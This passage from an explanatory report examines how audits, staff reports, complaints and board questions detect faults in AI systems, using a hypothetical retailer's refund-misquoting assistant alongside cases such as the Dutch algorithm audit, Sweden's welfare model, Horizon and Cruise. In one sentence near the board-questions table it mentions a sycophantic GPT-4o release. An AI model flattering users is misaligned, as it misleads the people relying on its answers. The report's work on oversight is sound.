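n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At the retailer, *p* is 1%, so the formula gives 298.1 and the auditor needs 299 conversations. When *p* is small, 3 divided by *p* is a good approximation.

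Graders also miss errors in the cases they read. If they recognise 80% of the faulty answers, the auditor has to replace *p* with 0.8 × *p*, which raises the required sample size to 373.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Sample needed, perfect graders | Sample needed, graders who recognise 80% | Chance that 60 conversations include a faulty one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 99.8% |
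| 5% | 59 | 74 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 6% |

A sample of 60 conversations is adequate for finding a fault that affects one conversation in 20, but it has only a 45% chance of including a case of the refund fault. If graders recognise 80% of errors, the chance of detecting it falls to 38%.

An auditor who reads 60 conversations and finds nothing wrong should therefore report that, at 95% confidence, the error rate could still be as high as 4.9%, or about 1,950 conversations a month. "No exceptions noted" would give the board a much more favourable impression.

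Finding a fault also takes fewer cases than measuring how often it occurs. A sample of 299 would contain about three wrong refund answers, giving a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 80 to 1,160 conversations a month. That is precise enough to start an investigation but not to estimate the cost of refunds.

Having one grader read a larger sample takes less work than having two graders read every case in a smaller one. If two graders miss errors independently, together they recognise 96%, and the sample can shrink from 373 conversations to 311. But reading 311 conversations twice means 622 readings. Neither method helps with an error that graders always miss, such as a wrong calculation in a metric they don't understand. The auditor can estimate how much graders miss by planting known errors. If she adds 20 wrong answers to the sample and the graders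 catch 16, they recognise roughly 80%.

The period the sample covers also matters. Suppose the auditor draws from a whole year of conversations and the update came two months before the end. The fault then affects one in 600 of the year's conversations, and a sample of 299 has only a 39% chance of including one. She would need 1,796 for a 95% chance. A sample from the current release is more useful for an AI system that changes every few weeks, though auditors of accounts have good reason to cover the full year.

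### Faults that affect small groups

Suppose 400 of the retailer's 40,000 monthly conversations are in Polish, and the assistant gives a wrong answer in 10% of those. That is a considerable risk for Polish-speaking customers, but it affects only 40 conversations a month, or 0.1% of the total. A random sample of 299 would contain about three Polish conversations and would have a 26% chance of including a faulty one. The auditor would have to read 2,995 conversations to raise that chance to 95%.

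For a stratified sample, she divides the conversations into groups and samples each group separately. A sample of 29 Polish conversations gives her the same 95% chance. She could cover ten such groups with 290 conversations, slightly fewer than in the simple random sample.

An auditor who samples some kinds of conversation more heavily than others has to weight the results. Suppose she reads 100 refund conversations and 200 others, and finds errors in 20 of the refund conversations and none of the others. The raw error rate is 6.7%, but refund conversations make up only 5% of the total, so the correct estimate for all conversations is 5% × 20%, or 1%.

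Stratifying works only for groups the auditor has thought of and can identify. The retailer's log records the language of each conversation but probably not whether the customer is elderly or has a disability. The auditor also has to compare outcomes between groups to find bias that shows up only across many decisions, as with the essay scores.

### How long a yearly audit takes

If auditors examine the assistant once a year, the next audit comes on average six months after a fault that starts at a random time. Suppose the auditors then take two months to grade the sample, discuss the findings and issue the report. Management learns of the fault after eight months on average, by which time the assistant has misinformed 3,200 customers. The delay is two months, with 800 customers misinformed, if the fault starts just before an audit, and 14 months, with 5,600 misinformed, if it starts just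 after one.

| Interval between audits | Time to report | Mean lag | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 months | 20 months | 8,000 |
| 1 year | 2 months | 8 months | 3,200 |
| 1 year | Same day | 6 months | 2,400 |
| 3 months | 2 months | 3.5 months | 1,400 |
| 3 months | Same day | 1.5 months | 600 |

The first row is realistic for a system that the auditors consider low-risk and review only every third year. The third row requires nothing extra, because an auditor who reads a wrong refund answer on Monday can tell the system's owner that afternoon and still include it in the report two months later.

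These figures assume that the first audit after the update finds the fault. If each audit has probability *d* of finding it, detection takes (1 − *d*)/*d* more audits on average. With a sample of 60, that adds about 14.5 months to the eight months, and the assistant misinforms about 9,000 customers before management hears of the fault. With a sample of 299, it adds less than three weeks.

An auditor can find the fault sooner by spreading the same work over the year. Suppose she reads 25 conversations a month, or 300 a year, always drawn from the latest month. She then finds the fault about four months after the update on average, compared with 6.6 months for a single yearly sample of 299. If 14 of the 25 concerned refunds, she would most likely find it in the first month. At three minutes a conversation, each month's reading takes 75 minutes.

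### Errors that had already reached readers

Survey evidence suggests that internal auditors find AI errors, but sometimes late. In Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26% of executives said internal audits had detected AI errors that had reached external audiences or board members. In the same survey, 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that no person had reviewed.

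Workiva polled 367 institutional investors and 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of whom were top executives. The poll ran in May, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. Workiva doesn't say how many executives answered this question. If all 847 did, the 26% is about 220 people.

The company sells software for corporate reporting, so it benefits if executives worry about errors in their reports. The survey is also about AI output in documents such as annual reports, where an accountant can often check a number against the ledger. Auditors may be worse at catching a support assistant's errors, which are scattered over thousands of conversations.

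The 26% is the share of surveyed executives who said audits at their organisations had found AI errors. Even Workiva's own chief accounting officer, Junko Swain, misquoted it in Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, referring to "the 26% of internal auditors finding AI errors". The figure also isn't a success rate for audits, because among the other 74%, some organisations may have had no such errors, others may not have audited their AI use, and others may have caught every error before publication.

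### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which reports to the Dutch parliament, carried out one of the better-known public audits of algorithms in 2022, before most governments used chatbots. It had first looked for existing criteria and found that the government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so it wrote its own in consultation with government organisations and published them in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, that first project also tested whether the framework was useful.

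*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) covers nine algorithms at nine organisations. The auditors looked for algorithms with a large effect on citizens and businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and included different policy areas and types of algorithm. Some of the nine were simple, such as one that finds the right address for a traffic fine. Others partly automated a decision, for example on housing benefit.

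In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that the three algorithms that met all the basic requirements were used for traffic fines, checking benefit payments and deciding whether someone is medically fit to drive. Six organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police had no check for bias in their system for forecasting where and when incidents were likely. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that judged the quality of passport photographs, and the office could not itself verify that the judgements were correct.

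In the published findings, the auditors describe missing controls and the harm that might follow. They don't report that the passport system wrongly rejected anyone's photograph or that the police forecasts were biased. But they did establish that the organisations couldn't have known whether such errors were happening, which is serious for a system that affects thousands of people. The natural next step would have been to test the passport system on a few hundred photographs of people with different skin tones.

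The state secretary for digitisation responded with immediate action, but the auditors called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". They also warned against simply switching algorithms off. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, which left its staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

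### A disputed finding in Sweden

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to decide which applicants for temporary parental allowance to investigate. The allowance compensates parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2018 an independent inspectorate, the ISF, reviewed the model and concluded that it "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The translation is from Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*.

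The ISF had tested the model's outputs by comparing each group's share of the mistakes in a random sample of applications with its share of the mistakes that the model detected. The agency rejected the conclusion, replied that it wasn't clear whether the comparison was an accepted way to test equal treatment, and kept using the model.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later obtained the inspectorate's data, which the agency had refused to release. The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were a random sample. The random sample made the test possible because it showed how often people in each group made mistakes, regardless of whom the model flagged.

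| Group | Likelihood of selection, compared with the opposite group | Likelihood of wrongful selection for people who had made no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Women | more than 1.5 times | more than 1.7 times |
| People with a foreign background | nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| People earning below the median | 2.97 times | more than 3 times |
| People without a degree | 3.31 times | more than 3 times |

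The agency could have pointed to another result in the same data. When the model flagged people with a foreign background, it was right 1.2 times as often as when it flagged people with a Swedish background. Both results can be true. Suppose a model flags ten of 1,000 people in one group, three of whom have made mistakes, and 25 of 1,000 people in another, nine of whom have made mistakes. It is right more often about the second group (36% against 30%), but 16 people in that group who had made no mistakes face an investigation, compared with seven in the first. Which comparison matters more is a question of policy that can't be resolved by analysing a sample.

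The model's treatment of women is harder to defend. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them slightly less often.

After the review, the agency wrote its own fairness procedure. A group fails the first step if its share of the model's selections is double or half its share of a random sample, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. Men made up 44% of the random sample, so their share of the selections could have fallen to just over 22%, or about 3.5 women for every man, without failing this step. When Lighthouse Reports applied the procedure to the 2017 data, only the group with higher education failed the first step, and it passed the second, so the model was acceptable under the agency's rules.

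It took seven years from the inspectorate's review for the agency to withdraw the model:

- In 2020 a data protection officer who had worked for the agency warned that it had no legal basis for profiling people, according to Amnesty International USA.
- In November 2024 the journalists published their analysis.
- In June 2025 IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, opened an inquiry. Its opening letter, IMY's *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article as one of its reasons.
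- In the summer of 2025 the agency stopped using the model, just over a month before it replied to IMY on 5 September.
- In November 2025 IMY closed the case. Because the agency no longer used the model, IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) does not rule on whether it had been lawful.

The sequence suggests that the press and the regulator got the model withdrawn when the inspectorate had not, although the agency gives a different reason. It told Computer Weekly, in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act. It also now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. It did not dispute the journalists' results, but argued that being selected for investigation does not disadvantage people because a person makes the final decision.

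The 2017 data can't show how the model behaved in later years, and the journalists never saw the model. No authority has settled whether the inspectorate was right. But the agency's management knew of the finding in 2018, so the seven-year delay that followed was in resolving it, not detecting it. If the agency and the inspectorate had agreed beforehand how to measure equal treatment and what limit to apply, the agency would have found it much harder to dismiss the result. The inspectorate's work was still useful because other people could test the model with the data it had collected.

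### Agencies that do not look

Sweden's national audit office examined the same agency and six others, including the police, customs and the tax agency, in *Ethnic discrimination* (2026). The report covers official decisions in general and isn't an audit of AI systems. It is relevant here because the auditors asked how an agency would find out if its decisions were discriminatory.

Auditors who examined seven agencies concluded that they were well prepared to handle complaints but rarely looked for discrimination themselves. Some saw no reason to look because they received few complaints. The customs service, for instance, carried out nearly 100,000 physical checks in 2024 and received 12 complaints of discrimination on grounds of ethnicity or age. Across all seven agencies, staff could name only two proven cases of ethnic discrimination between 2015 and 2025.

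Most of the agencies check the quality of their decisions, but Riksrevisionen considers these checks unlikely to reveal discrimination unless a file contains openly expressed prejudice. The tax agency had someone review about 1,000 cases for biased language and found none, but it did not compare outcomes for different groups. One agency's representatives said a reviewer would notice only by chance if decisions differed between people with Swedish and foreign names.

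Agencies that looked found problems that no complaint had revealed. Staff at the Social Insurance Agency tended to assume that people with foreign names didn't speak Swedish, so they wrote letters instead of phoning, which could delay those cases. An applicant would notice only a longer wait, but colleagues can notice the habit by listening to each other's calls, a method the agency has used for some benefits.

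The Swedish government replied in August 2026 that it agreed there was a risk of undetected discrimination. It asked the Equality Ombudsman to help agencies investigate their own decisions and declared the audit report closed. Its response included no follow-up test, so the auditors would have to return to learn whether the agencies now look for discrimination.

An organisation can make such comparisons without an outside auditor. Computer Weekly describes a February 2024 internal assessment of a model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to choose benefit claims for fraud checks. The department found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability and nationality. The public learned of this through a freedom-of-information request.

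### Do audits reward paperwork?

Critics of audits object that organisations learn to produce the documents auditors ask for, whether or not their systems work. For example, an auditor who checked only that the Swedish agency had a fairness procedure and followed it could have approved a model that was more than three times as likely to select people without a degree.

A survey by the audit firm Schellman, which Accounting Today also describes, similarly suggests that many organisations expect to pass an audit despite recent problems. Of the AI governance professionals who responded, 74% believed they could pass an AI compliance audit today, and 65% said their organisations had had AI incidents or near misses in the past two years. If both questions went to the same people, at least 39% gave both answers. This evidence is weak because Schellman sells audits, an organisation may have repaired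 its faults since, and one that records near misses may be better run than one that records nothing.

Defenders of control testing can reply that some weaknesses don't appear in outputs. Six of the Dutch organisations didn't know who had access to their algorithms. A sample of outputs would not have revealed this, because every output could be correct until somebody misused that access. Controls also apply to future updates, whereas 299 correct answers from release 14 don't guarantee that release 15 will answer correctly. And an auditor can't grade outputs without paperwork such as an inventory, a log and a written refund policy.

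This reply justifies testing controls in addition to outputs, but not instead of them. At three minutes a conversation, one person can read 299 in about 15 hours, which is a small part of most audits. The retailer's auditors should include a graded sample in every audit of the assistant and question the criteria, since a lenient limit can turn a bad result into a pass.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

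Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, applies to developers of frontier models. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). This duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires such an audit of frontier developers.

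The law bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that auditors must also follow generally accepted auditing standards. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

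How much the auditors will test is less clear. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a compliance audit, which could mean checking that the developer followed its own safety framework. Crowell & Moring describe an examination of model risks and mitigations, which could include running the models. A developer could pass a narrow compliance audit even if its model misbehaved in a way the framework did not cover.

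The retailer is not a frontier developer and has no duties under this law, but its model provider may. When the first summaries appear, the retailer can ask which model versions the auditors examined and whether they tested any outputs. If the provider has replaced the model since, the retailer will have to test the new version itself.

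## How board questions bring problems to light

An auditor at the retailer can read 299 conversations with the support assistant, but a director usually reads none. The board meets a few times a year and learns about the assistant from managers' papers. A director's question can still expose the refund fault if it prompts someone to collect new evidence or pass on evidence that hadn't gone beyond the lower levels of the organisation.

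Suppose a director asks how often the assistant gets the refund terms wrong. If nobody has measured this, the head of customer service must have someone compare conversations with the policy, who will probably find the fault in an afternoon. If the returns desk reported the error weeks ago and the report is still in a shared inbox, the search for an answer may turn it up. But a question the head of customer service can answer from memory will reveal nothing new.

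### Do boards ever find AI faults first?

There is very little evidence that board questions bring AI problems to light. In the cases described so far, the first news came from customers, staff, outside investigators or the developer's own engineers, and no published account describes a director's question uncovering the problem.

Such accounts would probably miss these cases even if they happened, because an employee who finds a fault while preparing a board paper will normally record it as the result of a test and leave out the director's part. An organisation can correct this by adding a line to its incident form for what prompted the check.

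Directors can also miss errors in the material they are given. In the Workiva survey, the AI errors that internal auditors found had already reached board members or readers outside the organisation. Boards also often ask their toughest questions only after an AI system has failed. According to ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information systems, boards then want to know who approved the system, who was overseeing it and why the warning signs were missed. Those questions help to assign responsibility, but by then someone else has already found the fault.

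### Questions that can return bad news

The assistant is wrong in one in five conversations about refunds, but this fault affects only 1% of all conversations. If a director asks "Is the assistant accurate?", the manager can truthfully reply that it is right 99% of the time, and the director moves on without learning about the fault.

Even a whole investigation can only repeat what management already believes if its purpose is to reassure. In 2010 the British Post Office commissioned an internal review of Horizon, its branch accounting software, after people had questioned the software's reliability. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive told to report false bill of health* describes evidence to a public inquiry that the review lacked objectivity and was designed to reassure.

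A better question for the retailer's board is "What was the error rate in last month's random sample, who graded it, and what was the worst case?" Management can answer only if someone has graded a sample and can show the worst conversation in it. If there was no sample, the board learns that management doesn't know the error rate.

| Question | Evidence it should produce | Signs of an evasive answer |
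|---|---|---|
| What was the error rate in last month's random sample, who graded it, and what was the worst case? | Sample size, number of errors, the grader's name and team, the full text of the worst conversation | A satisfaction score, a percentage without a sample size, or examples that the system's own team picked |
| On which topic, or for which group of customers, does it do worst? | Error rates by topic and language | One average for everything |
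| What has changed since we last met, and what did tests show before and after? | A list of changes to the model, prompt and software, with test results | "Only minor updates" |
| How did we learn of the last three faults, and how long had each been going on? | Start date, detection date and the person who noticed | Dates that begin with the first complaint, or "no incidents" |
| Which warnings did management decide not to act on? | The warning, the decision, the reason and who decided | "All issues are closed" |
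| When did someone last plant an error, and which checks caught it? | The planted error and the result of each check | The number of checks that passed |
| Could we find every customer who got a wrong answer? | The result of a timed trial on a real or invented fault | "We keep full logs" |

OpenAI's board would have done well to ask about ignored warnings before the company released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Asking about planted errors would have exposed Wu's 67 empty checks.

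A manager who answers "we don't know" isn't being evasive if they also say who will find out and by when. Directors should be more suspicious of a manager who answers a different question. For instance, a manager asked about the assistant's wrong answers may describe how many tests the team ran or how quickly the assistant replies. The minutes should record the original question so that the board can ask it again.

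ISACA suggests four other questions, about where the organisation uses AI, how it assesses risk over a system's lifetime, how it manages suppliers' AI and how it includes ethics in oversight. It says directors don't need to be technical experts, but they do need to know who can answer these questions credibly. The first question is as useful to a board as an inventory is to an auditor, but a manager could answer all four with written policies alone.

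Directors can also read conversations themselves. Ten chosen at random have only about a 10% chance of including the refund fault, but ten chosen at random from conversations about refunds have an 89% chance. Two directors could read ten refund conversations and check them against the refund policy in half an hour.

### How long a question takes

The retailer's board meets every three months, so a fault that starts at a random time has been present for an average of 1.5 months by the next meeting. If a director asks about refund errors at that meeting and management answers at the following one, the fault is detected an average of 4.5 months after it began. By then, the assistant has misinformed an average of 1,800 customers. The delay ranges from three to six months, depending on when in the quarter the fault began.

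That calculation assumes someone asks the right question at the first opportunity. If directors ask it at only one meeting in four, chosen at random, they learn of the fault an average of nine months later.

| How the board asks | Mean lag | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| At one meeting in four, with an answer at the next meeting | 13.5 months | 5,400 |
| At every meeting, with an answer at the next meeting | 4.5 months | 1,800 |
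| At every meeting, with an answer within two weeks | 2 months | 800 |
| Standing request for a monthly sample, with errors going straight to the system's owner | 0.5 months | 200 |

All four rows assume that the evidence will show the fault once someone collects it. The standing request works fastest because it no longer depends on the board meeting. It also takes the least attention from directors, since the board asks once and staff do the work every month.

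A standing request for a sample of the assistant's answers becomes predictable. A team that knows which topics the board will see may polish the answers on those topics and neglect others. The board can reduce this risk by having internal audit draw the sample and by adding one unannounced topic each quarter.

### What the Post Office board heard about Horizon

The calculation leaves out what happens to an answer on its way to the board. The Post Office's Horizon system was conventional software, but the evidence about its failure shows in unusual detail how bad news can weaken before it reaches a board. The software made it look as if money was missing from branches, and the Post Office prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran them. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, there were about 1,000 prosecutions, and managers at the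 Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, knew the system had flaws.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) has published only the first volume of its report, which covers the victims' suffering and compensation. Its chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that he was still some months from completing the other five, so the inquiry has not yet published its conclusions about the board. The best available analysis is *Reflections on a Selection of Evidence Before the Inquiry* by Dawson and Steward (2024), two governance experts whom the inquiry instructed. They examined three episodes they had chosen themselves and gave professional opinions, but did not try to establish the facts.

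Outside investigators from the firm Second Sight examined complaints about Horizon. In their interim report, published on 8 July 2013, they said they had so far found no system-wide problem, but they described two incidents in which bugs had affected 76 branches. They also criticised the Post Office for failing to find the root causes of problems. The report had no executive summary, and the executives didn't write one for the board.

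Directors first heard the substance of the investigators' findings on 1 July, on a call they had expected to be about the company's strategic plan. The chief executive, Paula Vennells, told them the investigators had found no systemic issues and that any large computer system would occasionally have "anomalies". The inquiry heard that she had asked colleagues for a weaker word than "bugs".

On 3 July the Post Office's general counsel, its most senior lawyer, heard a summary of what the company's prosecuting solicitors had concluded. They considered the company's expert witness in Horizon cases unreliable and said the company would have to disclose new material to people convicted in its prosecutions. The written advice arrived on 17 July, the day after the board met. A half-page annex to the board's papers said that lawyers had advised a review of criminal cases, but it didn't mention the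 witness.

The general counsel had written the paper and was waiting outside the boardroom to present it. The company secretary asked whether to bring her in, since she knew the detail, and the chair said no. The chair told the inquiry that she first heard of the advice in November 2020, more than seven years after the meeting.

The directors did challenge management at that meeting, complaining at length about how it had handled Second Sight's review. Dawson and Steward think this left little room to discuss the findings. They distinguish criticism of executives' performance from questions about the problem itself, such as "Is this the whole story?" and "What really is the risk?" The board paper listed the possibility that some convictions were unsafe. If a director had asked why the lawyers wanted a review, the rest might have come out, although only the person outside the room could have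 answered fully.

The Post Office's wording also drew attention away from the harm. In November 2013 a list of the company's main risks put "allegations relating to the integrity of the Horizon system" first. When the risk is described as allegations, the natural response is to defend the software rather than re-examine the cases of people who may have been wrongly prosecuted. The retailer's managers could make the same mistake on a small scale by reporting "negative comments about refunds on social media" instead of saying that the assistant may be quoting the wrong terms.

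### Cruise, where more than 100 employees knew by morning

News of a problem can also fail to get passed on even when many people know about it. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

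California suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging. The next day, Cruise and its General Motors parent companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report to their boards, based on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents, found that Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October. Cruise (2024) filed the report with a California regulator.

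In meetings that day, staff showed or tried to show officials a video of the accident and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody told those officials that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that their car had caused the first collision.

In notes on the full report, the software engineer Dan Luu lists two other points where information was lost or staff were overruled. On 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. About a week later, a paralegal sent the federal road safety agency a written report that left out the dragging, because nobody had told the paralegal to include it.

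Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told regulators, so its report is only indirect evidence about boards. But a board paper can fail in the same two ways. Its author may not know the most important fact, or may leave it in the attached evidence and assume that directors will spot it. The Post Office's annex similarly mentioned the case review but left out the main reason for it. A director can guard against this by asking the author to say aloud what the worst fact in the paper is.

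The investigation also shows how thoroughly a board can learn about an event when it pays to find out. The work took three months and began 22 days after Cruise's leaders learned of the dragging. Fortune (2024) reports that General Motors had largely let Cruise run independently before the accident. Afterwards, General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and changed its board.

### Why managers hold back bad news

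Deliberate withholding of incidents appears to be common, at least in cybersecurity. VikingCloud's *Nearly 80% of Cybersecurity Leaders Fear They Could Be the Target* (2025) reports that 48% of 200 cybersecurity leaders surveyed had not told their executives or board about a material incident in the past year. Of those, 86% had withheld more than one. Their main reasons were fear of financial or reputational harm if the incident became public (44%) and fear that leaders would punish them (40%).

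The survey is weak evidence about AI faults because VikingCloud sells security services and the respondents were answering about cyberattacks. SC Media's *Survey finds half of cyber leaders withhold breach reports* reports lawyers' cautions that the survey was narrow and gave no details of company size. It is also unclear how many boards were uninformed. VikingCloud refers to executives "or" the board, whereas IT Brew's *Nearly half of cyber leaders claim they’ve hidden a material cybersecurity incident* (2025) refers to the board "and" the executive team. A manager who told the chief executive but not the board might have counted as withholding under the first wording but not the second.

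The reasons are more useful than the percentage because they match what Dawson and Steward say about executives. Whether an executive passes on bad news depends partly on whether she understands it and sees it as a serious risk. It also depends on what she expects to happen next, such as a fair hearing from the board or simply blame. Dawson and Steward warn that harsh criticism in the boardroom can make executives less willing to reveal problems later.

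How a board reacts to answers affects the quality of the answers it gets later. If the head of customer service reports a 1% error rate and loses her bonus, she may check fewer or easier cases next quarter. The board should judge her on how soon she found the fault and what she did about it. It should treat a concealed fault far more severely than a reported one, and say so before anything goes wrong.

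### What American law expects of directors

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems. The principle comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision about a healthcare company. Under later case law, directors can breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one but consciously ignore problems reported through it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing poor judgement, so most such claims fail.

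Two later cases survived motions to dismiss. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no process requiring managers to report on food safety. Managers had received warnings, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. Blue Bell pointed to its compliance with food regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court said this didn't show that the board had tried to monitor safety.

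The 2021 *Boeing* decision followed two 737 MAX crashes that involved faulty flight-control software and killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no regular way of monitoring aircraft safety and had not treated the first crash as a warning. The court let the claim proceed, and the parties later settled for $237.5 million. In both cases the judges had to assume the shareholders' allegations were true, so neither ruling established what the directors had done.

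Delaware's courts don't appear to have decided a comparable claim about an AI system. The duty would fit a robotaxi company well, because its business depends on the safety of one regulated product. It fits the retailer badly because, even if a support assistant breaks consumer law by misquoting refund terms, it would be hard to show that the directors acted in bad faith by not asking about it. In 2022, a Delaware court dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had breached, which suggests that courts are reluctant to treat every technical failure as a failure of oversight.

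Other rules are more specific about what directors should receive. California's SB 53, for example, requires quarterly reports. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could form a committee and give it no useful information without breaking any law.

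A board committee can receive evidence of problems, and the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing allegedly had no such committee. But the Post Office had an audit and risk committee, and Horizon was at the top of its list. Figures on how many boards have an AI committee, or discuss AI regularly, therefore tell us little about how well they oversee it. A more informative survey would ask how many boards received a measured error rate last quarter and who measured it. ISACA says that governance in many organisations lags behind their use of AI, which is plausible, but it relies on practitioners' opinions and gives no figures.

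### Do directors have the expertise and time?

Many directors know little about AI, and a board may spend ten minutes on a support assistant at a quarterly meeting, or none. At the Post Office, funding and commercial survival dominated the board's agenda, and directors tended to regard Horizon as an operational matter for executives. A board that tried to check every system itself would do it badly and neglect its other work.

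Dawson and Steward doubt that a director with a general background in technology or law would have given the Post Office's board the specialist advice it needed, because knowledge of one part of a field often doesn't extend to another. They say that boards normally fill gaps in their expertise by commissioning experts who report to them without going through the executives.

Internal auditors in many organisations already have direct access to the audit committee, which avoids the loss of information that occurs when findings pass up through each level of management. If the auditor who graded the retailer's conversations reports to the committee herself, it can hear about every problem she found. The committee should also meet her regularly without management present, so that a request for a private conversation doesn't look like an accusation.

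Direct access wouldn't have been enough at the Post Office. Its executives and board commissioned a lot of advice from accountants, auditors and lawyers over the years, but according to Dawson and Steward, people didn't know what to do with it. As early as 2004, an independent expert in a court case reported that Horizon was defective, and nobody who read the report passed it further up the organisation.

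An expert's findings are more likely to reach the board if she writes the summary herself and presents it in person, with management's response on a separate page. The board can then ask management which findings it disputes and what it will do about the others, and record a date for each action. Directors can do this without understanding how a language model works. The retailer's directors, for example, only need to notice that the assistant gave a figure of 60 days when the policy is 30.

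A board with limited time mostly has to choose which systems to examine closely. The full board can leave the assistant to its audit committee, which needs one page a quarter with the sample size, the error rate, the worst conversation and any overdue repairs. The full board should spend longer on a system that can injure people or take away their income, and ask for an answer between meetings if the page is missing.

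## Comparing the channels by speed and reliability

The table shows how each channel performs on the retailer's refund fault under the assumptions made so far.

| Channel | Mean detection lag | Conversations affected | Main cause of misses | Main cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from staff | 10 days | 130 | Staff see muddled answers as normal | Staff mistake a correct but unpopular answer for an error |
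| Complaints, counted by topic | 1.8 months | 700 | Customers don't notice the error or don't complain | Chance variation across 50 topics |
| Quarterly board question | 4.5 months | 1,800 | Directors ask about averages or accept an answer from memory | A news story or anecdote starts a search for a fault that doesn't exist |
| Yearly audit of 299 conversations | 8 months | 3,200 | Auditors test paperwork or read too few conversations | Graders apply vague criteria and mark acceptable answers as wrong |

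The lower two rows are more optimistic than the upper two. They assume that a director asks the right question at the first meeting and that the first audit finds the fault, whereas the upper two allow for people who don't notice the fault or don't report it.

### What would change the order

Staff reports are the fastest channel here, but that ranking depends on guesses about how many wrong answers staff see, recognise and report. If staff reported only one in ten of the errors they recognised, the first report would take about as long as the complaint alarm. If they also saw only 1% of the wrong answers instead of 5%, the wait would exceed eight months, and even the yearly audit would be slightly faster.

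Complaints could also overtake staff reports. The table assumes that the retailer waits until it has counted five complaints in a month. About eight misinformed customers complain each month, before any filing errors. If three of them quote the assistant's words and someone forwards those complaints the same day, the first arrives after ten days on average. The order of the top two channels therefore depends largely on whether anyone reads complaints as they come in.

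The audit and the board question come last because they are infrequent. If either used a monthly sample of refund conversations, it would come ahead of the complaint alarm.

A ranking by speed also undervalues the slower channels. If the retailer runs the top two channels as in the table, the complaint alarm goes off before the first staff report only about 3% of the time. The retailer should still count complaints, because staff may never see the next fault.

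### How fraud comes to light

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these channels for AI faults. The best substitute is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, for which the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected 2,402 investigated cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration before detection |
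|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by police | 2% | 24 months |
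| Confession | 1% | 14 months |

Tips include both complaints and incident reports, which this comparison treats as separate channels. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Tips from employees therefore revealed about 24% of all the frauds, more than internal audit did, and tips from customers revealed about 9%. The list has no category for board questions; the closest is probably management review.

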